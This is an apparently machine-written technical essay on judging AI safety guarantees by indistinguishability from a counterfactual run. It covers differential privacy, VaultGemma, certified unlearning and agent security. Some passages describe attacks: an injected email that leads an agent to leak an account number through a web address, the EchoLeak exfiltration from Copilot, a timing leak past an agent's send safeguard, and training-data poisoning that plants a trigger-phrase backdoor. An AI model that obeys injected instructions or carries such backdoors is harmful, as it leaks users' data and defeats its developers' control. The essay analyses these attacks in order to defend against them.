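# Equivalence to a Counterfactual Run as a Standard for AI Safety Guarantees

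## Runs, inputs and what it means for two runs to be indistinguishable

Under some safety guarantees, an AI system behaves as it would have if it had never seen a certain input. The best-known example is differential privacy, a property of randomized procedures that statistical agencies and machine-learning teams use to protect the people in their data. Researchers have since built guarantees of the same kind for deleting data from trained models and for protecting AI agents from malicious text.

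In the first of three cases, a hospital trains a model on patient records, and one patient wants nobody to be able to tell from the model that her record was among them. In the second, a company discovers that it trained its language model on a document about making a dangerous pathogen, and it wants the model it would have had without that document. The third involves an AI agent, meaning a language model that can call tools such as email or a web browser. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives an example in which Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent has looked up her account number, and the email contains an instruction to fetch a page from the attacker's site with that number in the address. If the agent obeys, its request gives the attacker the number.

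This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in content that an agent reads, which the agent may obey as if its user had given it. Prompt injections have worked against real products. In the EchoLeak attack, which Dongol (2026) analyses in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, an email got Microsoft 365 Copilot to put the user's data into the web address of an image in its answer, and the user's software then fetched the image.

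A run is one execution of a training procedure, or of a deployed model or agent, from its inputs to everything an observer sees. The counterfactual run is the run that would have happened if a stated input had never been present. The patient, the company and Alice all want the same kind of promise, which is that an observer trying to tell the two runs apart can do no better than guessing, or only a little better. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, give a typical version for a Google language model of that name: its response to any query is "statistically similar" to that of a model that never trained on the text in question.

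### Five choices

That promise has a definite meaning only once someone specifies which input is removed, what else stays fixed, what the observer sees, how close the two runs must be, and whether the promise holds for every dataset or only the one at hand.

The input removed in the counterfactual run is often smaller than people assume. For VaultGemma it is a sequence of 1,024 consecutive tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. The developers split long documents into several sequences, so a patient whose history spans many of them gets a weaker guarantee for the whole history than for any one sequence. Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that if many sequences contain a fact, the model will in general be able to supply it. In the email example, by contrast, removing the whole input would make the standard too strict. A summary has to depend on the email, so every useful summariser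 would fail a comparison with a run that had no email. Dongol therefore compares the agent with a reference agent that still reads untrusted content but never obeys it.

The strength of a guarantee can depend on what the counterfactual run holds fixed. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2019) shows this with a survey about a genetic disease in which Ada and her son Byron both take part. If the counterfactual run changes only Ada's row in the database, the survey's result can shift only by the amount that its privacy guarantee permits for one row. If the counterfactual run instead changes Ada's disease status itself, Byron's row may change too, because some of his genes come from her, and the effect on the result can be twice as large. Differential privacy limits how much Ada's own row can affect the result, but it does not stop anyone from learning about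 Ada through Byron's row.

A language model samples its words, so two runs on the same input usually differ. A definition of indistinguishability must therefore also specify how to handle this randomness. Differential privacy compares the probability distributions of the two runs. Dongol's framework gives both runs the same random seed and compares single outcomes. Dongol's paper on integrity does not fix the randomness, and Dongol notes that, as a result, its criterion also rejects an agent whose misbehaviour comes from its own sampling and not from the attacker.

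An observer of a trained model might see only its answers, or its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or versions of the model from before and after a deletion. For agents, Dongol distinguishes attackers who see the contents and order of messages from attackers who also see the timing, or who see which requests the agent's safeguards refused. Two runs can be indistinguishable to one of these attackers but not to another. In one example, Alice approves the exact text of a reply, and a safeguard lets the agent send only that text, once. An injected instruction makes the agent try to send a private value first. Normally the safeguard blocks the attempt and the reply goes out on schedule, but if the private value equals the reply, the message goes out one step early. The attacker receives the same single message either way, so only an attacker who sees the timing learns whether the private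 value equals the reply.

Tschantz and colleagues prove that differential privacy is equivalent to a limit on the effect of changing one data point, provided the limit holds for every population the data might come from. A limit that holds for the actual population alone does not imply differential privacy, so a developer who has checked only the current data has not shown that the limit will hold for future data.

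### Measuring closeness

The strictest measure is exact equivalence, which requires the two runs to give the observer identical results, or identically distributed results if the runs involve chance. No observer can then tell the runs apart better than by guessing, however much computing power she has. But a procedure that meets this standard for every record of every dataset must ignore its data, because removing all the records one after another would never change the distribution of its output.

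The usual relaxation is (ε, δ)-indistinguishability. Let P(S) be the probability that the observer's view falls in a set S in the actual run, and Q(S) the same probability in the counterfactual run. The two runs are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every set S,

P(S) ≤ e^ε · Q(S) + δ  and  Q(S) ≤ e^ε · P(S) + δ.

*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) uses the standard definition, in which a procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two databases that differ in one individual, the probability of any set of outputs on one database is at most e^ε times its probability on the other, plus δ. When both parameters are zero, the two runs are exactly equivalent. ε caps the ratio between the two probabilities, while δ permits events that happen in one run and never in the other, as long as their total probability is at most δ. δ has to be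 tiny, because a procedure that picks one record at random out of n and publishes it in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, yet exposes somebody every time. VaultGemma has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

These numbers are easier to judge as limits on a test. Suppose the observer looks at the output and announces either that the record was there or that it was not. Take S to be the outputs on which she announces that it was. P(S) is then her true-positive rate and Q(S) her false-positive rate, so the definition becomes

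true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

Applying the other inequality to the outputs outside S gives a second limit: the true-negative rate is at most e^ε times the false-negative rate, plus δ. *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026) gives both limits for δ = 0. Kairouz and colleagues prove that differential privacy is equivalent to both limits holding for every test and every pair of neighbouring databases.

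Here is the highest true-positive rate that the two limits leave open to an observer with 1% false positives, for δ near 0:

| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

At ε = 8 the first limit is about 30, which does not constrain a probability, so only the second still applies. A guarantee with ε = 8 therefore allows for an observer who detects the record almost every time and seldom raises a false alarm. There may be no such observer, because the bound is only an upper limit and the procedure may do far better in practice, but the proof alone gives no reason to expect that.

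An observer can also use the bound to find a minimum value for ε. If δ is 0 and we ignore sampling error, an observer who reaches 10% true positives at 1% false positives has shown that ε is at least ln 10, about 2.3, whatever the developer claimed. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) describes this practice, called privacy auditing, as a way to get an empirical lower bound on ε.

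The guarantee also applies to anything later computed from the output, a property called post-processing. Suppose an analyst takes the output y and computes f(y), which might be a summary of a model's answers or a second model trained on them. The value f(y) lies in a set T exactly when y lies in the set of outputs that f maps into T. That set is one of the sets S in the definition, so the inequality already covers it. If f makes random choices of its own, the inequality holds for each possible outcome of those choices, and so it holds on average.

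As Kairouz and colleagues state, post-processing preserves a guarantee only if the later computation has no access to the data except through the first output. If a hospital releases a private model and then trains it further on the same patients' records, the proof does not cover the further-trained model. Post-processing also explains why it matters whether a proof concerns a model's weights or its answers. The answers are a function of the weights and the questions asked, so a guarantee against an observer of the weights also covers an observer of the answers, but the converse does not hold.

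### Claims about one run and claims about two

Alice might demand that her agent never send her password. One transcript in which the agent sends it is enough to show a violation. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a similar rule, that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. A single execution can also show a violation of this rule.

A single transcript may not be enough to tell whether the agent behaved as if the email had never arrived. Suppose a transcript shows the agent reading the email and then moving a meeting to Friday. One possible agent would have moved the meeting anyway, while another moved it because the email contained an instruction to do so. Both produce this transcript, but only the first meets the requirement. Clarkson and Schneider call such a requirement a hyperproperty. An ordinary property is a set of permitted executions,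 and a system has the property if all its executions belong to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, with each system represented by the set of all its executions.

If a system is deterministic, an engineer can sometimes refute the guarantee by running the system once with the email and once without it, and finding a difference that the guarantee forbids. Clarkson and Schneider prove that a requirement which two finite executions can refute can be checked as an ordinary property of a larger system, made of two copies running side by side, so standard proof methods still apply. If the system samples its outputs, two runs can differ by chance, so the engineer needs to run it many times with the email and many times without it, and compare the output frequencies.

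*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) examines what finite evidence can settle about programs in general. If a rule bans some action, watching long enough catches every violator, but no checkable rulebook can clear every safe program. If the rule is that a published report must read the same whichever of two secret memos went in, no procedure can confirm every breach either. One copy of the report may have stopped where the other goes on, and an outsider cannot tell whether that copy has stopped or is only slow. This is a worst-case result about all programs with unlimited running time, and a proof for one particular system may well exist.

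Engineers also have to be careful about changing a system after the proof, because removing behaviours can break a rule that compares runs, though it can never break a rule about single runs. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a system can output 0, 1 or a secret bit, so the possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. Removing the options to output a fixed 0 or a fixed 1 leaves a system that always outputs the secret.

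### Origins in security and cryptography

The comparison goes back at least to *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). In it, Goguen and Meseguer wanted to state precisely that one group of users on a shared computer cannot affect what another group sees. Their test deletes the first group's commands from the sequence of all commands and runs the machine again on the rest. The policy holds if, for every possible sequence, the second group gets the same output in both runs. In one of their examples, a file does not exist at the start, and an observer in the second group must still be told that it does not exist, whatever the first group has done to it. This property is called noninterference, and it means that changing a protected input never changes what a given observer sees. It requires exact equivalence for every input, and Tschantz and colleagues point out that it is identical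 to differential privacy with ε = 0. Dongol argues that it is too strict for a useful agent.

Cryptographers use a similar comparison to define a secure cipher. Their definition, semantic security, compares an eavesdropper who has the encrypted message with someone who has the same background knowledge and knows the message's length, but doesn't have the encrypted text. The cipher is secure if the eavesdropper can do essentially no better than that person at working out information about the original message. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) explains that a definition can't simply require the eavesdropper to output no information about the message, because she may already know that it is in English.

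Canetti (2001), in *Universally Composable Security*, traces the general form of the idea to Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson in 1987. They imagine an ideal execution in which all parties give their inputs to a trusted party, who computes the results and returns them. A real protocol is secure if attackers can do no damage to it that they could not also do in the ideal execution. In Canetti's version, an outside observer called the environment supplies the inputs, collects the outputs and then guesses which execution it was dealing with. The ideal execution can be a completely different process, as Dongol's reference agent is, and not just the real one with an input missing. Deletion-compliance, a cryptographic definition of honouring a request to erase someone's data, uses the same pattern.

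Cryptography usually measures closeness by computational indistinguishability, which considers only observers with a feasible amount of computing power and requires their advantage in telling two runs apart to become negligible as the security parameter (roughly, the key length) grows. An (ε, δ) bound holds even against observers with unlimited computing power, but it usually allows them a non-negligible advantage.

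### Ten records and a mean

We can try these definitions on a small dataset in which nine people have the value 1 and one person has the value 11. Everybody knows that all values lie between 1 and 11. A clerk publishes the mean, which is 20/10 = 2. Without the person whose value is 11, the mean would have been 9/9 = 1.

The input to remove is the record with value 11. The other nine records stay fixed, and the observer sees the published mean. Because nothing here is random, an observer who knows the other nine records can tell the two runs apart with 100% true positives and no false positives. No value of ε allows this unless δ is 1. She can also recover the value 11 by multiplying the mean by ten and subtracting 9, the sum of the other nine records.

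The verdict changes for an observer who learns only whether the mean is above 5. This observer gets "no" in both runs, so the runs are exactly equivalent for this record in this dataset. That equivalence doesn't hold for every dataset. With nine 5s and one 11, the mean is 5.6, and removing the 11 lowers it to 5, which changes the answer from "yes" to "no". The choice of record also matters. Removing one of the 1s from the original data moves the mean only from 2 to about 2.11, whereas removing the 11 moves it by 1, the most that any single record out of ten can move it given the known range.

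## What differential privacy proves about each training record

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should teach nobody anything about a person that they could not have learned without it. *Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2006) proved that no useful database can meet this goal and offered a weaker one, which compares a run that used a person's record with a run that did not.

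### Why the promise is relative

Suppose that people's exact heights are private, and that a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. An observer who knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can use the database to work out Gross's exact height. Without the database, the observer knows very little about Gross's height. Dwork points out that this works whether or not Gross's record is in the database.

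The proof turns the example into a method that works on any useful release. A useful release gives its readers some answers, w, that they could not have predicted. In the proof, an informant who has seen the data wants to leak a secret y. The informant extracts from w a string r of nearly random bits, as long as y, and gives an observer the bitwise sum of y and r, along with instructions for extracting r. Anyone without the release sees only random bits, but an observer who has it can look up w, compute r and subtract it to get y. Noise in the release does not prevent this, because a variant of the method still recovers r when some of the answers in w are wrong.

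Such an informant is far-fetched, since someone who wants to leak a secret could just tell it. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, concede that their adversary is "arguably contrived", but they conclude that "the obstacle is usefulness itself". Encryption avoids this problem because the intended reader has a key and the eavesdropper does not, whereas the analyst who is meant to learn from a database may also be the snooper.

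Background knowledge causes the same trouble in ordinary cases. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes a medical study which finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer that knows a man smokes may then raise his premiums. The study has harmed him, but it would have harmed him just as much if he had refused to take part, because it would have reached the same conclusion. Preventing this harm would require preventing the finding, but the researchers can still promise him that taking part will make almost no difference to what happens to him.

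Differential privacy makes that promise precise. The probability of any result of the study with his record is at most e^ε times its probability without his record, plus δ, and the same bound holds with the two cases swapped. The insurer computes its decision from the study's output and whatever else it knows, so by post-processing the same limit applies to the decision. If he would have a 1% chance of losing his cover without taking part, then with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, taking part raises that chance to at most about 1.65%.

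### Noise on the mean of ten records

The clerk who publishes the exact mean of ten values breaks the promise, because an observer who knows nine of them can recover the tenth. The clerk can keep it by adding random noise from a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, before publishing. This is the Gaussian mechanism. The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity Δ, which is the most that one record can change the answer in any permitted dataset. Dwork and Roth prove that, for ε below 1, the release is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the standard deviation σ of the noise exceeds

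√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · Δ/ε.

Changing one record can move the mean of ten values between 1 and 11 by at most 1, so Δ = 1. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the square root is about 4.84, so the clerk needs noise with a standard deviation of about 4.84 / 0.5, or 9.7.

Suppose the clerk then publishes 12. The true mean is 2 with the person whose value is 11, and 1 without that person, so the noise was either 10 or 11. The bell curve is so wide that 12 is only 1.12 times as likely with the person in the data as without. The ratio exceeds e^0.5, about 1.65, only if the published number is above 48. That requires noise of almost 4.8 standard deviations, which happens less than once in a million releases, and δ covers such cases.

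Noise of this size also makes the release useless, since everybody already knew that the mean was between 1 and 11. More data fixes this. With 10,000 records in the same range, one record can move the mean by at most 0.001, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.0097 gives the same guarantee.

The clerk also has to limit how often he publishes. If he released the mean of the ten records 10,000 times with fresh noise, an observer could average the releases to reduce the noise to about 0.1 and then tell a mean of 2 from a mean of 1. The simplest rule for repeated releases is to add up their ε values and, separately, their δ values, which gives 10,000 releases a total ε of 5,000.

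### Training on clipped and noisy gradients

Repeated releases are an especially serious problem in machine learning because training uses the data thousands of times. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples and computes how the model's error on them would change if each weight changed slightly. These numbers form the gradient, which the program uses to shift the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. One unusual patient record could have a huge gradient, and ordinary training does not limit how far a single record can move the weights.

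*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) introduced the private version of gradient descent that developers now use. In the notation of *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), each step goes as follows:

1. Draw a random batch, and compute the gradient g(x) of each example x separately.
2. Clip each gradient to a length of at most C by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖g(x)‖). If C is 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is.
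3. Sum the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each coordinate, and divide by the batch size.
4. Subtract a small multiple of the result from the weights.

After clipping, adding or removing one example changes the sum of the gradients by a vector of length at most C. The sum therefore has sensitivity C, and the third step is the Gaussian mechanism applied to a vector. Developers who clip gradients for reasons other than privacy can usually clip the batch average, but the privacy proof requires clipping each example's gradient before averaging. Computing these separate gradients is the slowest part of the method, according to *How to DP-fy ML* (2023).

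A procedure called the privacy accountant then computes the total ε and δ. Simply adding up the values for each step gives a larger total than necessary. The 2016 paper's accountant instead tracks the privacy loss, the logarithm of the ratio between the two runs' probabilities of producing the same output, and treats it as a random quantity. The loss is very unlikely to be near its worst case at every one of thousands of steps, so the total is much lower for the same noise. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) surveys later accountants, several of which refine this idea. Random batches lower the total further, because a record can affect only the steps that include it, and the observer does not know which steps those are. Since the accountant counts the privacy loss from every step, the guarantee also holds against an observer who has saved the weights after each one.

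### What privacy costs in ability

When Google released VaultGemma in 2025, its one billion weights made it the largest language model with public weights trained with differential privacy from the start. Training ran for 100,000 steps with σ = 0.61 and about 518,000 sequences in a typical batch, which gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The dataset contains 13 trillion tokens, so a given sequence enters only about four steps on average.

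The batches are enormous because larger batches reduce the noise in the average. The program adds the same amount of noise to the sum whatever the batch size, so dividing by 518,000 leaves noise of about a millionth of C in each coordinate. Sinha and McKenna advise developers to train a much smaller model on much larger batches than they would without differential privacy.

The model is much weaker than its non-private counterpart, Gemma 3. These are some of the scores in the VaultGemma team's technical report (2025), in percent:

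| Test | VaultGemma (1B) | Gemma 3 (1B) | GPT-2 (1.5B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-E, school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the developers consider VaultGemma comparable to non-private models from roughly five years before its release. The largest relative gap is on trivia, probably because a piece of trivia may appear in only a few sequences. In return, VaultGemma does not seem to reproduce its training data. The developers gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and never detected it producing the next 50, whereas every non-private Gemma model did so at a detectable rate.

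In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found that a private model makes false claims about facts it failed to learn, rather than leaving them out. They had models write encyclopedia articles and used another language model to check each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, an average of 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, against 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although it is older than the Wikipedia articles. The automatic checker's verdicts often differed from those of human annotators. But when annotators rated articles by a different pair of models, one fine-tuned privately and one not, they also found more unsupported claims from the private model.

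In a second experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 15 epochs (passes through the data) on invented facts about the capitals of fictional places. Without noise, the pre-trained version of GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per epoch. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per epoch, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per epoch.

None of this violates the guarantee, because the counterfactual run uses the same clipping and noise. A model can be almost indistinguishable from the one produced by its counterfactual run while both make many errors.

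In September 2026 Ramesh and colleagues still used VaultGemma as their example of private pre-training. The VaultGemma team has since worked on tools for private fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) presents these tools. Developers can fine-tune larger models privately, but the guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data, and the model may already have memorised private text in pre-training. The model may also learn little from private fine-tuning. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, on recent Wikipedia articles. On new AI topics, the share of correct claims was 37.7% after fine-tuning without privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The original model, which had never seen the articles, scored 32.9%.

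### Records that go together

Differential privacy limits one record's effect on the output. People often mistake this for a limit on what the output reveals about a person, and Tschantz and colleagues trace a long dispute among researchers to this confusion. Some researchers say that differential privacy assumes independent records, or an observer who already knows every record but one. Others, including its inventors, say that it assumes neither.

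Tschantz and colleagues settle the dispute by separating observing a record from setting it. In the survey that Ada and her son Byron took part in, if we observe that Ada's record shows the genetic disease, Byron's record probably shows it too. Both records then shift the survey's result in the same direction, and the probability of a given result can change by more than a factor of e^ε. Ruling this out requires either independent records or an observer who already knows Byron's. But setting Ada's record to "positive" leaves Byron's unchanged, so the limit of e^ε holds however strongly the two records are correlated. Setting a record is like pausing a program in a debugger and overwriting one variable, which changes only what the program computes from that variable.

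Differential privacy limits a causal effect, measured as the relative risk used in clinical studies, which is the probability of an outcome with an intervention divided by its probability without it. The causal reading is more useful for safety because an engineer can use it to state what the training procedure guarantees without assuming anything about where the data came from. It also shows how the protection weakens for relatives. If ε is 1 for each record and five family members either all have a condition or all lack it, a given result can be up to e⁵, or about 148, times as likely in one case as in the other.

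### Poisoned documents

The limit for a group follows from removing its records one at a time. Let P₀ be the probability of some event when all k records are present, and Pⱼ its probability after the removal of j of them. The definition gives P₀ ≤ e^ε · P₁ + δ and P₁ ≤ e^ε · P₂ + δ, and substituting the second inequality into the first gives

P₀ ≤ e^(2ε) · P₂ + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

After k removals, the factor is e^(kε) and the added term is at most k · e^((k−1)ε) · δ, the form Dwork and Roth give.

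This bound applies to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to change how the model behaves. The counterfactual run is the one without the planted documents. Suppose that a certain bad behaviour would arise in that run with a probability of one in a million. With VaultGemma's ε and δ, the bound allows the following:

| Planted sequences | ε for the group | Highest probability of the behaviour |
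| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0.0007% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 10 | 2.2% |
| 6 | 12 | 16% |
| 7 | 14 | no limit |

Real attacks can use far more than seven. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch with planted documents meant to teach a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger phrase. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger and normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 planted documents. With 250, it worked on models of every size from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

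If a developer guaranteed ε = 2 for each document, the group bound for 250 documents would have ε = 500. The factor e^500 has 218 digits, so the bound rules out nothing. With VaultGemma's δ, the δ term alone exceeds 1 at about a dozen documents. VaultGemma's own guarantee is weaker because it protects sequences of 1,024 tokens, and the planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens. The 250 documents would fill at least 411 sequences, which raises the group ε to at least 822.

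The attack could still fail even when the bound doesn't rule it out. Souly and colleagues trained their models without differential privacy, and its clipping and noise might well stop a backdoor that relies on 250 documents, since GPT-2 at ε = 13 could not learn an invented fact from 60 appearances per epoch. But a developer would have to test this, because the privacy guarantee gives no reason to expect it.

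### Bounds for one training run

Differential privacy has to hold for every possible dataset, including those where changing one record would affect the model far more than it would in the real dataset. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) instead computes bounds for a given dataset and training procedure. It first specifies which changes to the data to allow, such as removing or replacing up to k examples. It then follows the training run and computes, at each step, a region that contains every set of weights the allowed changes could have produced by then. In the simplest version, the region is an interval for each weight. If every set of weights in the final region gives the same answer to a question, no allowed change to the data could have altered that answer.

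The ten records show why this can work where the group bound fails. Suppose the clerk publishes only whether the mean is above 5. The ten values sum to 20, and the most an attacker can do with three replacements is change three of the 1s to 11s, which raises the sum to 50 and the mean to exactly 5. The answer stays "no" after any three replacements, so the clerk can certify it without adding noise. The certificate applies only to this dataset. If the records were nine 5s and one 11, replacing a single record could change the answer.

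A certificate from Abstract Gradient Training is never wrong, but the method can fail to certify a safe answer because its regions may include weights that no allowed dataset would produce. A certificate also doesn't protect privacy by itself. Whether one exists depends on the data, so announcing it can reveal information about the data. To protect privacy, Sosnin and colleagues use their bounds to calculate how much noise to add to a model's predictions. If the predictions are stable on the actual data, they can add less noise than the worst possible dataset would require.

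### Facts in many records

The patient who wanted nobody to know that her record helped train a hospital's model gets roughly what she asked for if ε is small and her record is a single unit. This protection holds whatever other databases an observer can consult. It also largely honours a later request to delete her record, since the model is already close to one trained without it. If her history fills many sequences, the hospital should make everything from one patient the unit, as Sinha and McKenna recommend wherever developers can tell whose data is whose. Duplicates also weaken the guarantee. VaultGemma's guarantee counts each copy of a sequence separately, and its training data includes some documents up to seven times, so ε is 14 for text with seven copies.

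The guarantee is much weaker for the company that trained on a document about making a dangerous pathogen. A document of 10,000 tokens fills about ten sequences, so at VaultGemma's setting ε is 20 for the whole document. The guarantee then allows the model to be almost 500 million times as likely to give the recipe as it would be without the document. Even a perfect guarantee for this document would not help if other papers and textbooks describe the same method. A model trained without the document would learn the method from them, as it would learn the link between smoking and cancer from the rest of the data, and could be just as dangerous.

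## What certified unlearning proves about deleted training data

Training with differential privacy limits the influence of every record from the start, including the great majority that nobody will ever ask the developer to remove. With machine unlearning, the developer trains the model as she likes and waits until a deletion request arrives. She then changes the model to remove the influence of the forget set, the training data she has to delete. The rest of the data is the retain set. A deletion procedure is certified unlearning if it comes with a proof that the resulting model is indistinguishable from one produced by a training run without the forget set.

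There are several such runs to choose from, and the value of a certificate depends largely on which one it uses.

### Retraining all of the model or part of it

The safest method is to discard the model and train a new one from scratch on the retain set. The result is exactly equivalent to a run without the forget set, with ε and δ both zero, because the forget set is not used to train it. But every deletion request requires a full training run, which for VaultGemma would mean another 100,000 steps.

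For some models, a record can be deleted without retraining. Cao and Yang introduced machine unlearning in 2015 with a method in which, as *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) explains, the learning algorithm uses a small number of sums instead of the individual records. In the example of the ten records, the clerk could keep the sum of the values, 20, and their number, 10. To delete the record with value 11, he subtracts 11 from the sum and 1 from the count, then publishes 9/9 = 1, exactly what he would have published without the record. This does not work for a neural network, because each training step starts from weights that earlier records have changed. A record therefore affects every later step, and there is no single term to subtract.

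Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, limit how far that influence can spread:

1. Split the data into shards, with each record in exactly one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, and pass no information between the models.
3. Within each shard, add the data slice by slice, and save the weights before each new slice.
4. To answer a query, put it to all the models and combine their answers, for example by majority vote.

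When a deletion request arrives, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held the record, starting from the weights she saved before training on the slice that contained the record. With 20 shards, this takes at most about a twentieth as long as a full training run, if training time is proportional to the amount of data. The method does not depend on the shape of the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, so it also works for neural networks.

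The result is exactly equivalent to running the same sharded procedure without the record, but not to training one large model on the whole retain set, and it may be much worse than that model. Each model in the sharded procedure learns from only a fraction of the data, and *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) calls the result an ensemble of weak learners. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning*, sharding does not hurt accuracy on simple tasks, but on complex ones developers need to combine it with other methods, such as starting from a model already trained on other data.

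*Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) notes that the savings also shrink when many people request deletion at once. Twenty requests for randomly chosen records affect about 13 of 20 shards on average, and a hundred requests affect nearly all 20.

Exactness also depends on how people choose their deletion requests. In *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) confirm that sharded retraining is exact if the requests do not depend on the models released so far. If people look at a released model before deciding, their requests can depend on how the data happened to fall into shards. The remaining records may then be split in a way that fresh random sharding would rarely produce. Gupta and colleagues obtain a guarantee for this case by drawing each shard independently of the others.

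### Correcting the model and hiding the error

A cheaper approach accepts a small error and hides it. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, do this for linear models whose loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Their method has three parts:

1. Correct the model. A single Newton step uses the slope and curvature of the loss to estimate where the lowest point would lie without the deleted record.
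2. Bound the remaining error. At the true lowest point for the retain set, the gradient is zero. After the correction a small gradient usually remains, and Guo and colleagues prove an upper limit on its size.
3. Hide the error with noise. Even a small leftover gradient could point in a direction that gives the record away, so the developer adds a random term to the loss when she first trains the model. An observer then cannot tell whether a leftover gradient comes from the deletion or from the random term.

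Each deletion adds to the error. The developer keeps a running total and retrains from scratch once the total exceeds what the noise can mask.

In the ten-record example, a one-step correction that estimates the effect of the 11 from the original ten records gives a mean of 1.1, where retraining gives 1.0. This error of 0.1 is the largest possible for any ten values between 1 and 11. (Guo and colleagues' Newton step uses the curvature of the retained data, so it would be exact for a mean, but it leaves an error for most other losses.) The clerk now needs enough Gaussian noise to hide a difference of 0.1. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the formula for the Gaussian mechanism gives a standard deviation of 4.84 × 0.1/0.5, or about 0.97. Differential privacy needs 9.7, ten times as much, because the noise has to hide the whole effect of a record, not just the error left after a correction.

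The advantage grows with the size of the dataset. With 10,000 records in the same range, one record can move the mean by 0.001, but the corrected mean is off by at most 0.0000001. Deletion then needs only a ten-thousandth of the noise that differential privacy needs.

However, the bound assumes that training reached the lowest point of the loss, and developers usually stop earlier. In *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026) tested the Newton step on a linear model that predicts distances in indoor photographs. After 1,000 training steps, the Newton step's certificate had an ε of about 4,000, which rules out nothing. The Newton step became competitive with their own method only after about 5,000 training steps.

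### Which run the result should match

Noise of 0.97 hides the difference between 1.1 and 1.0 only if the counterfactual run also adds noise. If the counterfactual run is a fresh retraining, it publishes exactly 1. The clerk's noisy result is almost never exactly 1, so an observer who sees any other number knows that data was deleted, and no useful certificate is possible.

Guo and colleagues can use fresh retraining as their reference because the random term in the loss makes the retrained model random too. This reference is of little use to a developer whose training is deterministic.

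Sekhari and colleagues proposed a different reference in 2021, and *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal, 2026) also uses it. In the counterfactual run, the developer trains without the forget set and then runs her deletion procedure with an empty request. The clerk would start from the nine 1s, have nothing to correct, and add the same noise as in the actual run. The observer then has to distinguish 1.1 plus noise from 1.0 plus noise, which is the comparison the 0.97 figure covers.

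*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) gives the loosest definition. It requires only that some "certifying algorithm", using the retain set alone, can produce output indistinguishable from the result of the deletion. Fresh retraining and the empty request are both special cases, but so is an algorithm that ignores its data and returns a model with all weights at zero. A developer who answers every deletion request by setting all weights to zero therefore satisfies the definition with ε = 0.

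Any of the three references is sufficient for the hospital patient, because none uses her record. The company with the pathogen document also needs the model to keep its other abilities. Fresh retraining gives the company exactly the model it would have had without the document. The empty request gives that model with added noise, so the company has to check separately how much ability the noise destroyed. A certificate that relies on an unspecified certifying algorithm doesn't guarantee that the model keeps any of its abilities.

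### Noisy fine-tuning for neural networks

The loss of a neural network is not bowl-shaped, so a bound on the leftover gradient does not show how close the corrected model is to a retrained one. Koloskova and colleagues avoid this problem by continuing to train the model on the retain set, with noise. In their main method, the developer first shrinks the weight vector, if necessary, to a length of at most C₀. Then, at each of T steps, she computes a gradient on the retain set, clips it to a length of at most C₁, updates the weights with learning rate γ, and adds Gaussian noise to every weight.

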